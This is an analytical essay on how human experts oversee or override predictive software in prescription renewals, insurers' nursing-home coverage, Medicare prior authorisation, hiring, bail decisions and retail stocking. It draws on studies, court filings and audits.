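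In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors' oversight is meant to decrease gradually. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* states that doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* states that doctors check 10% of cases in the second phase. It reports that seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, so a doctor was approving every renewal.

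In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Between them, the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those, and about 22 would get neither doctor's approval. In the next phase, a pharmacy could receive those 22 before any doctor had looked at them.

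The 97% figure is generous, because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second doctor might also have objected to some that the first had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers called 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a delay, but it could let through more that a doctor would have stopped.

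It is hard to say what agreement rate should be enough. In a second pilot, the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate with doctors above 98% for the first 250 decisions and above 99% for the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would not meet that standard. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, which suggests that a human doctor might not meet the standard either.

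Agreement with doctors also cannot show that an AI outperforms them, because a better system would sometimes disagree with them and be right. To find out, Utah would have to compare how patients fare after the AI renews a prescription with how they fare after a doctor does.

Medical bodies object mainly to the loss of oversight. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, which it had learned about only after launch. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined. The state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), stressed that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. This addresses the board's worry about that phase but not about later ones. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

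John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk, because medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

An AI system may not have the patient's full record, so it could miss something the patient's regular doctor might know, such as a recent blood test that makes a familiar drug unsafe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to existing health records, and compared this with the information doctors normally have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may not read the full record either. The state's presentation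 lists improved record requirements among its changes to the pilot.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that began in September, in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before the app issues it. For the next 500, the app issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

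The Nolla app limits the harm from mistakes by treating only adults, excluding severe acne and oral drugs, and choosing from treatments approved in advance. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the Nolla pilot and two others approved with it could eventually provide medications and care plans without human review. Utah has also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

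Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device, which could require FDA review. She also questioned whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

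## Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

The insurer UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The company does not appear to have published a check of these estimates against doctors' decisions, like the one Utah is doing before it lets an AI system renew prescriptions alone. Journalists and former employees say staff nevertheless had to treat the estimate as a target. UnitedHealth says the estimate was only a guide and that doctors made the decisions.

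The patients belong to Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer keeps more when members use less care. An average nursing-home stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). A nursing home usually has the opposite incentive, because it earns more when patients stay longer. Its clinicians can advise a patient to stay, but if the insurer stops paying, she has to leave or pay for the care herself.

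### From similar patients to a discharge date

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages nursing-home care for insurers and that UnitedHealth bought in May 2020. The Hospitalist summarises how it works, according to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The software takes a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares her with a database of 6 million past patients, and estimates her length of stay and a target discharge date.

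Suppose five similar patients needed 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28 days of care, an average of 17. An insurer that stopped paying after day 17 would cut off two patients too early, one by 11 days. If the nursing home sent people home as soon as they were ready, the other three would already have left, so the cut-off would affect only patients who still needed care. Stopping payment at the average makes sense only if nursing homes often keep patients after they are ready to leave.

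The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than patients in traditional Medicare, but did as well or better. These results suggest that some stays are too long, but not that nH Predict can identify which ones.

How long past patients stayed may also differ from how long they needed to stay. Medicare's rules require a co-payment after 20 days, so some patients may have left then because they could not afford to stay. A model trained on their records could accurately predict when patients leave and still be wrong about when they are ready to leave.

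Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder. In June 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, although her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that she was owed payment for over three weeks of care. Security Health Plan was a naviHealth client, but UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth in 2019.

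### How the estimate became a target

STAT reported that naviHealth told its staff to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) notes that the target did not account for differences in patients' health. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, a summary of the series, employees who did not follow the predictions risked being fired.

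A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgment. Suppose a care coordinator has 100 patients whose estimated stays average 17 days, or 1,700 days in total. If the target applies to the total, a 3% margin allows her 51 extra days and a 1% margin allows 17. With the 1% margin, one patient who needs 11 extra days would use most of her allowance. To give a second patient as many, she would have to end other patients' stays early.

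Such a target would also make the software look accurate. If coordinators arrange for stays to end on the predicted day, the predictions will look nearly perfect in the records, whether or not the patients were ready to go home. To find out whether nH Predict outperforms treating clinicians, naviHealth would have to compare the software's estimates with the clinicians' for patients whose stays neither had influenced, and then check how those patients recovered.

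### UnitedHealth's account

In its court filing *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan. The company says naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether Medicare's rules cover a patient's care, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the case and decides.

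This account and STAT's could both be largely true. Even if a doctor makes every denial, the coordinators choose which cases the doctor sees. Coordinators with a target to meet will tend to refer patients as the predicted date approaches. The doctor then reviews a file without examining the patient, and there are about 16 coordinators for every medical director. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the doctor would have the formal authority to keep paying, but much of the real authority would lie in the estimate and the target.

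### The Lokken lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken, a member of a UnitedHealth plan, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, along with other members or their families. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies this.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that these two survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The central question is therefore whether the company kept that promise.

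The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company paid, evaluated and disciplined care coordinators. But the company does not have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code, so the lawsuit might establish who made the decisions but not whether the predictions were accurate.

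No court has ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, calls the allegation false and says neither side had yet questioned any witnesses under oath about the facts. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

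### What the Senate found

Prior authorisation means asking the insurer's permission before care begins. According to figures obtained by Senate investigators, in 2022 UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied far more such requests for care after a hospital stay than it had in 2019, although its overall denial rate hardly changed.

| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
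| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Nursing homes | 1.4% | 12.6% |

The Senate subcommittee notes that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. CVS, another large insurer, had a fairly stable denial rate for care after a hospital stay over the same period, so an industry-wide change seems an unlikely explanation.

These figures cover admissions, but the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about how long patients stay. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 says a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it meant the algorithm decided admissions. The company was also introducing other automated tools at the time, so the figures cannot show what nH Predict contributed.

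A rising denial rate does not show that the new denials were wrong. In early 2021, UnitedHealth tested a different model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review. Denials rose, and the company said this was because reviewers were finding evidence they had previously missed. That may be true, but someone independent would need to check the denials to test it.

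### Why successful appeals do not measure the error rate

Critics often cite appeals as evidence that insurers' denials are wrong. The Lokken complaint, for example, says that patients win more than 90% of appeals against nH Predict denials and presents this as the software's error rate. It also says that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If 0.2% of denials lead to an appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, insurers or judges reverse about 2 denials in every 1,000, and the appeal results provide almost no evidence about whether the other 998 were wrong.

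Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. Twenty patients appeal, and the reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Appealed and upheld | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Not appealed | 88 | 892 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 100 of them wrong, and patients appeal 20 and win 12. The appeals succeed 60% of the time, although only 10% of denials are wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The other 88 wrong denials stand, so appeals correct only 12% of the insurer's mistakes. The same appeal results could occur if as few as 12 or as many as 992 of the denials were wrong.

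Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The error rate is then

e = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Appeal statistics provide a and r, but not u. When few people appeal, u determines almost the whole result.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published the most detailed figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined 19 insurers' decisions on nursing-home admissions in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and 95% of the appeals succeeded. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of those. Insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

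Insurers reversed 95% of the 18% of nursing-home denials that were appealed, or about 17% of all nursing-home denials. If every reversed denial was a mistake, at least 17% were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since nobody reviewed the other 82%. The same calculation with KFF's appeal figures for two more expensive kinds of facility makes the nursing-home denials look less unusual.

| Facility | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
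|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Nursing home | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Some reversals may not be admissions of error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) points out that the original request may have lacked paperwork that the doctor later supplied. KFF's analysis of care after hospital suggests another reason. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's quality rating. The insurer may therefore be better off reversing the denial, particularly if few patients appeal. But this incentive cannot fully explain the 95%, because insurers also had it with rehabilitation facilities, where they reversed fewer than half of the appealed denials.

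A better way to measure errors is to review a sample of denials whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13% should have been approved under Medicare's rules. According to KFF, more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. The audit covered many kinds of care and did not test nH Predict, but the comparison shows that the success rate of appeals can be much higher than the error rate among all denials.

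An insurer can also improve its appeal record without correcting most of its mistakes. The Senate subcommittee found that a UnitedHealth working group met in December 2022 to discuss using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal successfully. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. But if the insurer in the example above identified the 12 patients who would win and approved their care at the start, none of the remaining eight appeals would succeed, and the other 88 wrong denials would still stand.

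### Rules that require a person to decide

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained in a memo that February that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end payment because of the prediction alone. The insurer must reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies for the care.

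This rules out an automatic cut-off on day 17. It is less effective against a target, because a doctor who feels pressure to agree with the estimate can still review the patient's file and record an individual decision. The Senate subcommittee recommended further rules to keep predictions from unduly influencing reviewers. Five months after the new requirements took effect, insurers were still denying nursing-home care and then reversing themselves when patients appealed, according to the inspector general's figures.

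California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has similar aims. An insurer's AI tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. But UnitedHealth says that doctors already make all of naviHealth's denials, so a law about who makes them would not by itself remove a 1% target. Federal law also largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 does not protect most nH Predict patients.

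To protect staff judgment, a rule would also have to bar insurers from evaluating or disciplining employees based on how closely they follow a prediction. Nurses who fear punishment for ignoring a sepsis alert need the same protection.

### Medicare's own experiment with AI review

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely required approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that patients there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

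The companies receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS holds that this does not reward denials, because it monitors the companies and can cut their payments or remove them from the pilot. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that penalty has little effect if few patients appeal. In the example of 1,000 denials, a company would lose its payment for 12 wrong denials and keep it for the other 88.

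The pilot started badly. Hanson reports that between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable denials. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. At the University of Washington's medical system, approval of urgent requests took one day before WISeR and 15 to 20 days under it, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports similar complaints from doctors and patients, along with officials' argument that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs.

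WISeR has reduced the use of the procedures it covers. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with others over the first six months. They found that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted procedures by about 20%, while procedures outside the pilot showed no significant change, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Levin-Scherz considers all the targeted procedures low-value care, although some patients might benefit from them.

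If most of the missing procedures were unnecessary, the pilot may be saving money and sparing patients pointless treatment. But the figures do not show which patients went without, or whether the companies refused their requests, took too long to answer, or discouraged doctors from asking. They also do not show that AI helped. Most of the comparison states had no prior authorisation for these procedures, so human reviewers without AI might have produced the same fall. To find out, CMS would need to compare reviewers with and without the software, and have independent doctors check a random sample of both groups' decisions.

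## Hiring managers and bail judges who overrule a prediction

Hiring managers and bail judges often work with software that predicts how people will behave, and they are usually free to ignore it. Economists have measured how their overrides affect results, which is much harder to do for overrides by nurses or insurers' staff. On average, overrides made results worse in both jobs, but about one bail judge in ten did better than the software.

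### A job test at fifteen firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential, but the paper compares it to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work. The test's vendor had worked out which answers predicted success in the job, and its algorithm rated about 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged HR managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

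The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Of the workers who had left by the end of the study, half had stayed no more than 99 days, and the firms had paid to train them for part of that time. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not yet. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

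Managers achieved that gain while remaining free to overrule the test. To find out whether they would have done better by following it more closely, Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions. An exception is a pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse colour and left the other unhired. The exception rate divides the number of such pairs by the largest number the manager could have produced:

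exception rate = (Y × g + R × (g + y)) / maximum

Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants left unhired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has passed over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, because she could have hired both reds, each ahead of eight applicants with better ratings. Her exception rate is therefore 25%, close to the study's average of 22%.

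### Private information or bad judgment?

An exception can be a good decision. In an interview, a manager may learn that a yellow applicant did the same job well for years. But she may also favour someone who shares her hobbies, or overrate her ability to read people. Hoffman and colleagues put both possibilities into a model in which the manager values each applicant at

(1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, which the manager can only estimate, and b is anything else that attracts her to the applicant. The weight k runs from 0 for a manager who wants exactly what the firm wants to 1 for one who ignores the firm's interests. Mistakes count as part of b, so a manager can have a high k without meaning any harm.

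Managers overrule the test more often when they know more about how well an applicant would do the job, but also when they are more biased. Telling the two apart therefore requires looking at how the hires turned out, as well as how often managers made exceptions. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

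Managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) made hires who stayed 6% less time. The test also lengthened stays by less where exceptions were common, by about 9% at a location whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26% at a location with an average rate.

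To check whether managers made exceptions when the green applicants were unusually weak, the researchers looked at people whom a manager had passed over but who got a job at the firm in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed roughly 14% longer than the red, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. This comes close to observing how long both the chosen and the rejected applicant would stay, although it leaves out everyone who never got a job at the firm.

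A bigger weakness is that the data record hires but not offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely but still possible. The firms also did not assign discretion at random, so the study cannot show exactly what would happen if they took it away.

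Some of the exceptions may still have been right, and a few well-chosen ones could improve on the test. But the HR managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their reasons for overruling the test were good. Managers who work alongside their hires, or who fill more complex jobs, might choose their exceptions better.

### The outcomes that bail judges never see

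After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case is over. Many American courts give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Comparing the judge's predictions with the score is difficult because researchers see these outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem ("labels" is the machine-learning term for the outcomes a model tries to predict).

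Researchers cannot assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. Suppose a man has a low risk score, but the judge jails him because he has threatened a witness, which the score does not reflect. Other men with his score behaved well after release, so a naive comparison would count the judge's decision as an error.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses several methods to get around this problem. One compares lenient judges with strict ones, which is possible because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. An algorithm then chooses ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If seven of those ten were among the 18 who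 committed crimes, 80 people are still released, as many as the strict judge released, but 11 of them commit a crime instead of 15.

We can make this comparison without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the lenient judge released all 90. But it only tests whether the algorithm is better at choosing additional people to jail, and can't show what would have happened if the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed had been released.

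In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, letting an algorithm decide in place of judges cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Courts have instead given judges a score and let them override it, so the benefit depends on which scores the judges override.

### Sixty-two judges who could override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their data cover 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

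A strict judge will have fewer crimes to answer for simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, M(algorithm) is that share among the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If she ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm, M(judge) − M(algorithm) is zero, even if she prefers to be stricter than the algorithm. A positive difference means that her ranking is worse.

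M(algorithm) is hard to measure because judges jailed some of those low-scoring defendants, and no one can observe whether they would have got into trouble if released. This is called the selective labels problem. For all defendants below a given score, Angelova and colleagues plotted the share each judge released against the share of those released who got into trouble. They drew a line through the judges' points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where it estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. They did not have to extend the line far, because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants.

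On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Letting the algorithm choose whom to release, with each judge's release rate unchanged, would prevent about 300 offences a year. The researchers estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That estimate is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, but the overall rates show how such a result is possible.

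| | Defendants | Misconduct if released | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 830 | 132 | 15.9% |
| Judges jailed | 170 | 15 | 9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 147 | 14.7% |

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. For every 1,000 defendants, that implies only about 15 cases of misconduct among the 170 who were jailed, or 9%. If the 14.7% estimate is a percentage point too low, the jailed group's rate would be about 15%, close to the released group's. But judges are supposed to jail the most dangerous defendants, so the jailed group should have been much riskier than the released group.

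Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than it does now. The number of incidents would rise from 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants because more people would be free. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how much harm it does to jail the 170 per 1,000 who are now detained.

### What the better judges did differently

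The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it no less often than other judges did, and they had no more experience, different politics or different legal training. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though the study does not establish why.

The difference seems to come from how judges use private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so they must have been drawing on something useful when they departed from their usual pattern. The other judges did worse than their imitation, and would have made better decisions if they had applied their own habits consistently and ignored everything else they knew.

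Some of what the judges knew distracted them. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted much. They were also more likely than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the unrelated defendants they saw over the next four shifts, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed.

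The better judges relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as supervision or treatment for addiction. If those conditions work, part of the judges' advantage comes from changing how defendants behave rather than predicting it more accurately. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

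The differences persisted, which suggests they reflect skill as well as luck. A judge whose misconduct rate looked one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of the data was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which ones are good, and a court could not identify the better judges by their credentials.

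### What happened when courts introduced risk scores

A randomised trial avoids some of these statistical difficulties by comparing similar cases with and without the software. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. The software was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The trial covered 1,891 cases in its first 12 months.

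| | Without PSA | With PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| No cash bail required | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |

Overall, the scores barely changed the judge's decisions or what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that they made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) used a randomised trial of a pretrial risk tool to compare judges' cash-bail decisions with those of algorithms. The tool did not make the judge more accurate, and decisions based on the risk score alone, or made by a large language model, were less accurate than the judge's.

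The other bail studies seem to contradict this result because they measured something different. Kleinberg and colleagues, and Angelova and colleagues, held the release rate constant, which tests how well an algorithm ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the decisions themselves. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the harm from a new crime is great enough.

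Judges may also have a better chance of improving on the score when they know more about the defendant. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

The studies also differ in what they count as release. *Triage Score* (2026), which uses a newer randomised trial in Utah to evaluate and improve the PSA, counts a decision not to require cash bail as release, even if the defendant does not get out. Angelova and colleagues count people who cannot pay their bail as detained. Under that definition, a judge can detain someone unintentionally by overestimating his savings, so some of the errors they measured may come from misjudging what defendants could pay rather than how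 risky they were.

Risk scores have had more influence on sentencing, but without clear benefits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that neither public safety nor incarceration rates detectably improved. An earlier version of the paper reported that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on bail, sentencing and parole, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

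### Do the experts have other aims?

An override that looks like a mistake may serve a purpose that the algorithm does not measure. A hiring manager might knowingly choose someone who will leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues tested this with data on hourly output for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. People hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive, and the data rule out all but a tiny gain. This is good evidence about speed, but hourly output does not measure honesty or politeness to customers. A manager may also want to give a struggling applicant a chance. The applicant might not consider that bias, but it would count as bias in the model because it does not benefit the firm.

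The objection is weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as without the weights. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

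A concern for treating racial groups equally does not explain the less accurate judges' poor results, because the more accurate judges in Angelova and colleagues' study also tended to be the fairer ones. About a third of the judges did produce smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce racial disparities while also reducing either crime or jailing.

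Neither study fully deals with mercy. A judge might release a risky defendant because he is the only person looking after his children. The law in the mid-Atlantic city forbids releasing him for that reason, and if he missed court, his release would count against her in the statistics. They can show that she failed at the job the law gave her, but not that she was wrong to care about the children.

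The objection largely succeeds in sentencing. Judges may lawfully consider how much punishment someone deserves as well as the risk of another crime. A 19-year-old may be more likely than a 50-year-old to reoffend but also less to blame for the crime. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had other aims. The lack of improvement in public safety therefore shows only that the judges did not use the scores mainly to improve safety, not that they were bad at predicting.

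Some of the other aims are self-interested. If a released defendant commits a murder, the judge may face public anger, whereas few people will hear about a harmless defendant who stayed in jail. A recommendation to release partly protects her from blame. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with the recommendation changing how much blame the judge risks.

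Elections can instead make judges less likely to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Afterwards they followed them at their usual rate again, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Some overrides therefore depend on how much criticism the judge expects, as well as on what she believes about the defendant.

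### Car parts

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts chain where the value of an override depended on the product. The chain supplies nearly half a million different parts, but a typical store has room for only about 25,000. A model predicts which parts will sell at each of thousands of stores, and a handful of managers can override it.

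*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants, the staff who decide what the stores stock, could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profit on some products and increased it on others.

This is easier to act on than a difference between judges. A company cannot tell from a merchant's CV whether her judgment is good, but it knows which products are new and which have years of sales data. A merchant who has just heard from a supplier that a part is failing early in a popular car knows something that isn't in the sales records yet. She probably has little to add to the prediction for a brake pad that has sold steadily for a decade.

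Retailers can also use merchants' knowledge without letting them change the tool's final answer. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that merchants could choose which products to carry while the algorithm decides how much of each to send to every store. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes a large field experiment at a spare-parts chain that tested whether to let merchants override the information that goes into the forecast. A merchant who knows about the failing part could then correct the forecast once, instead of overruling the tool for each store.

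## Teachers and drivers judged by an algorithm

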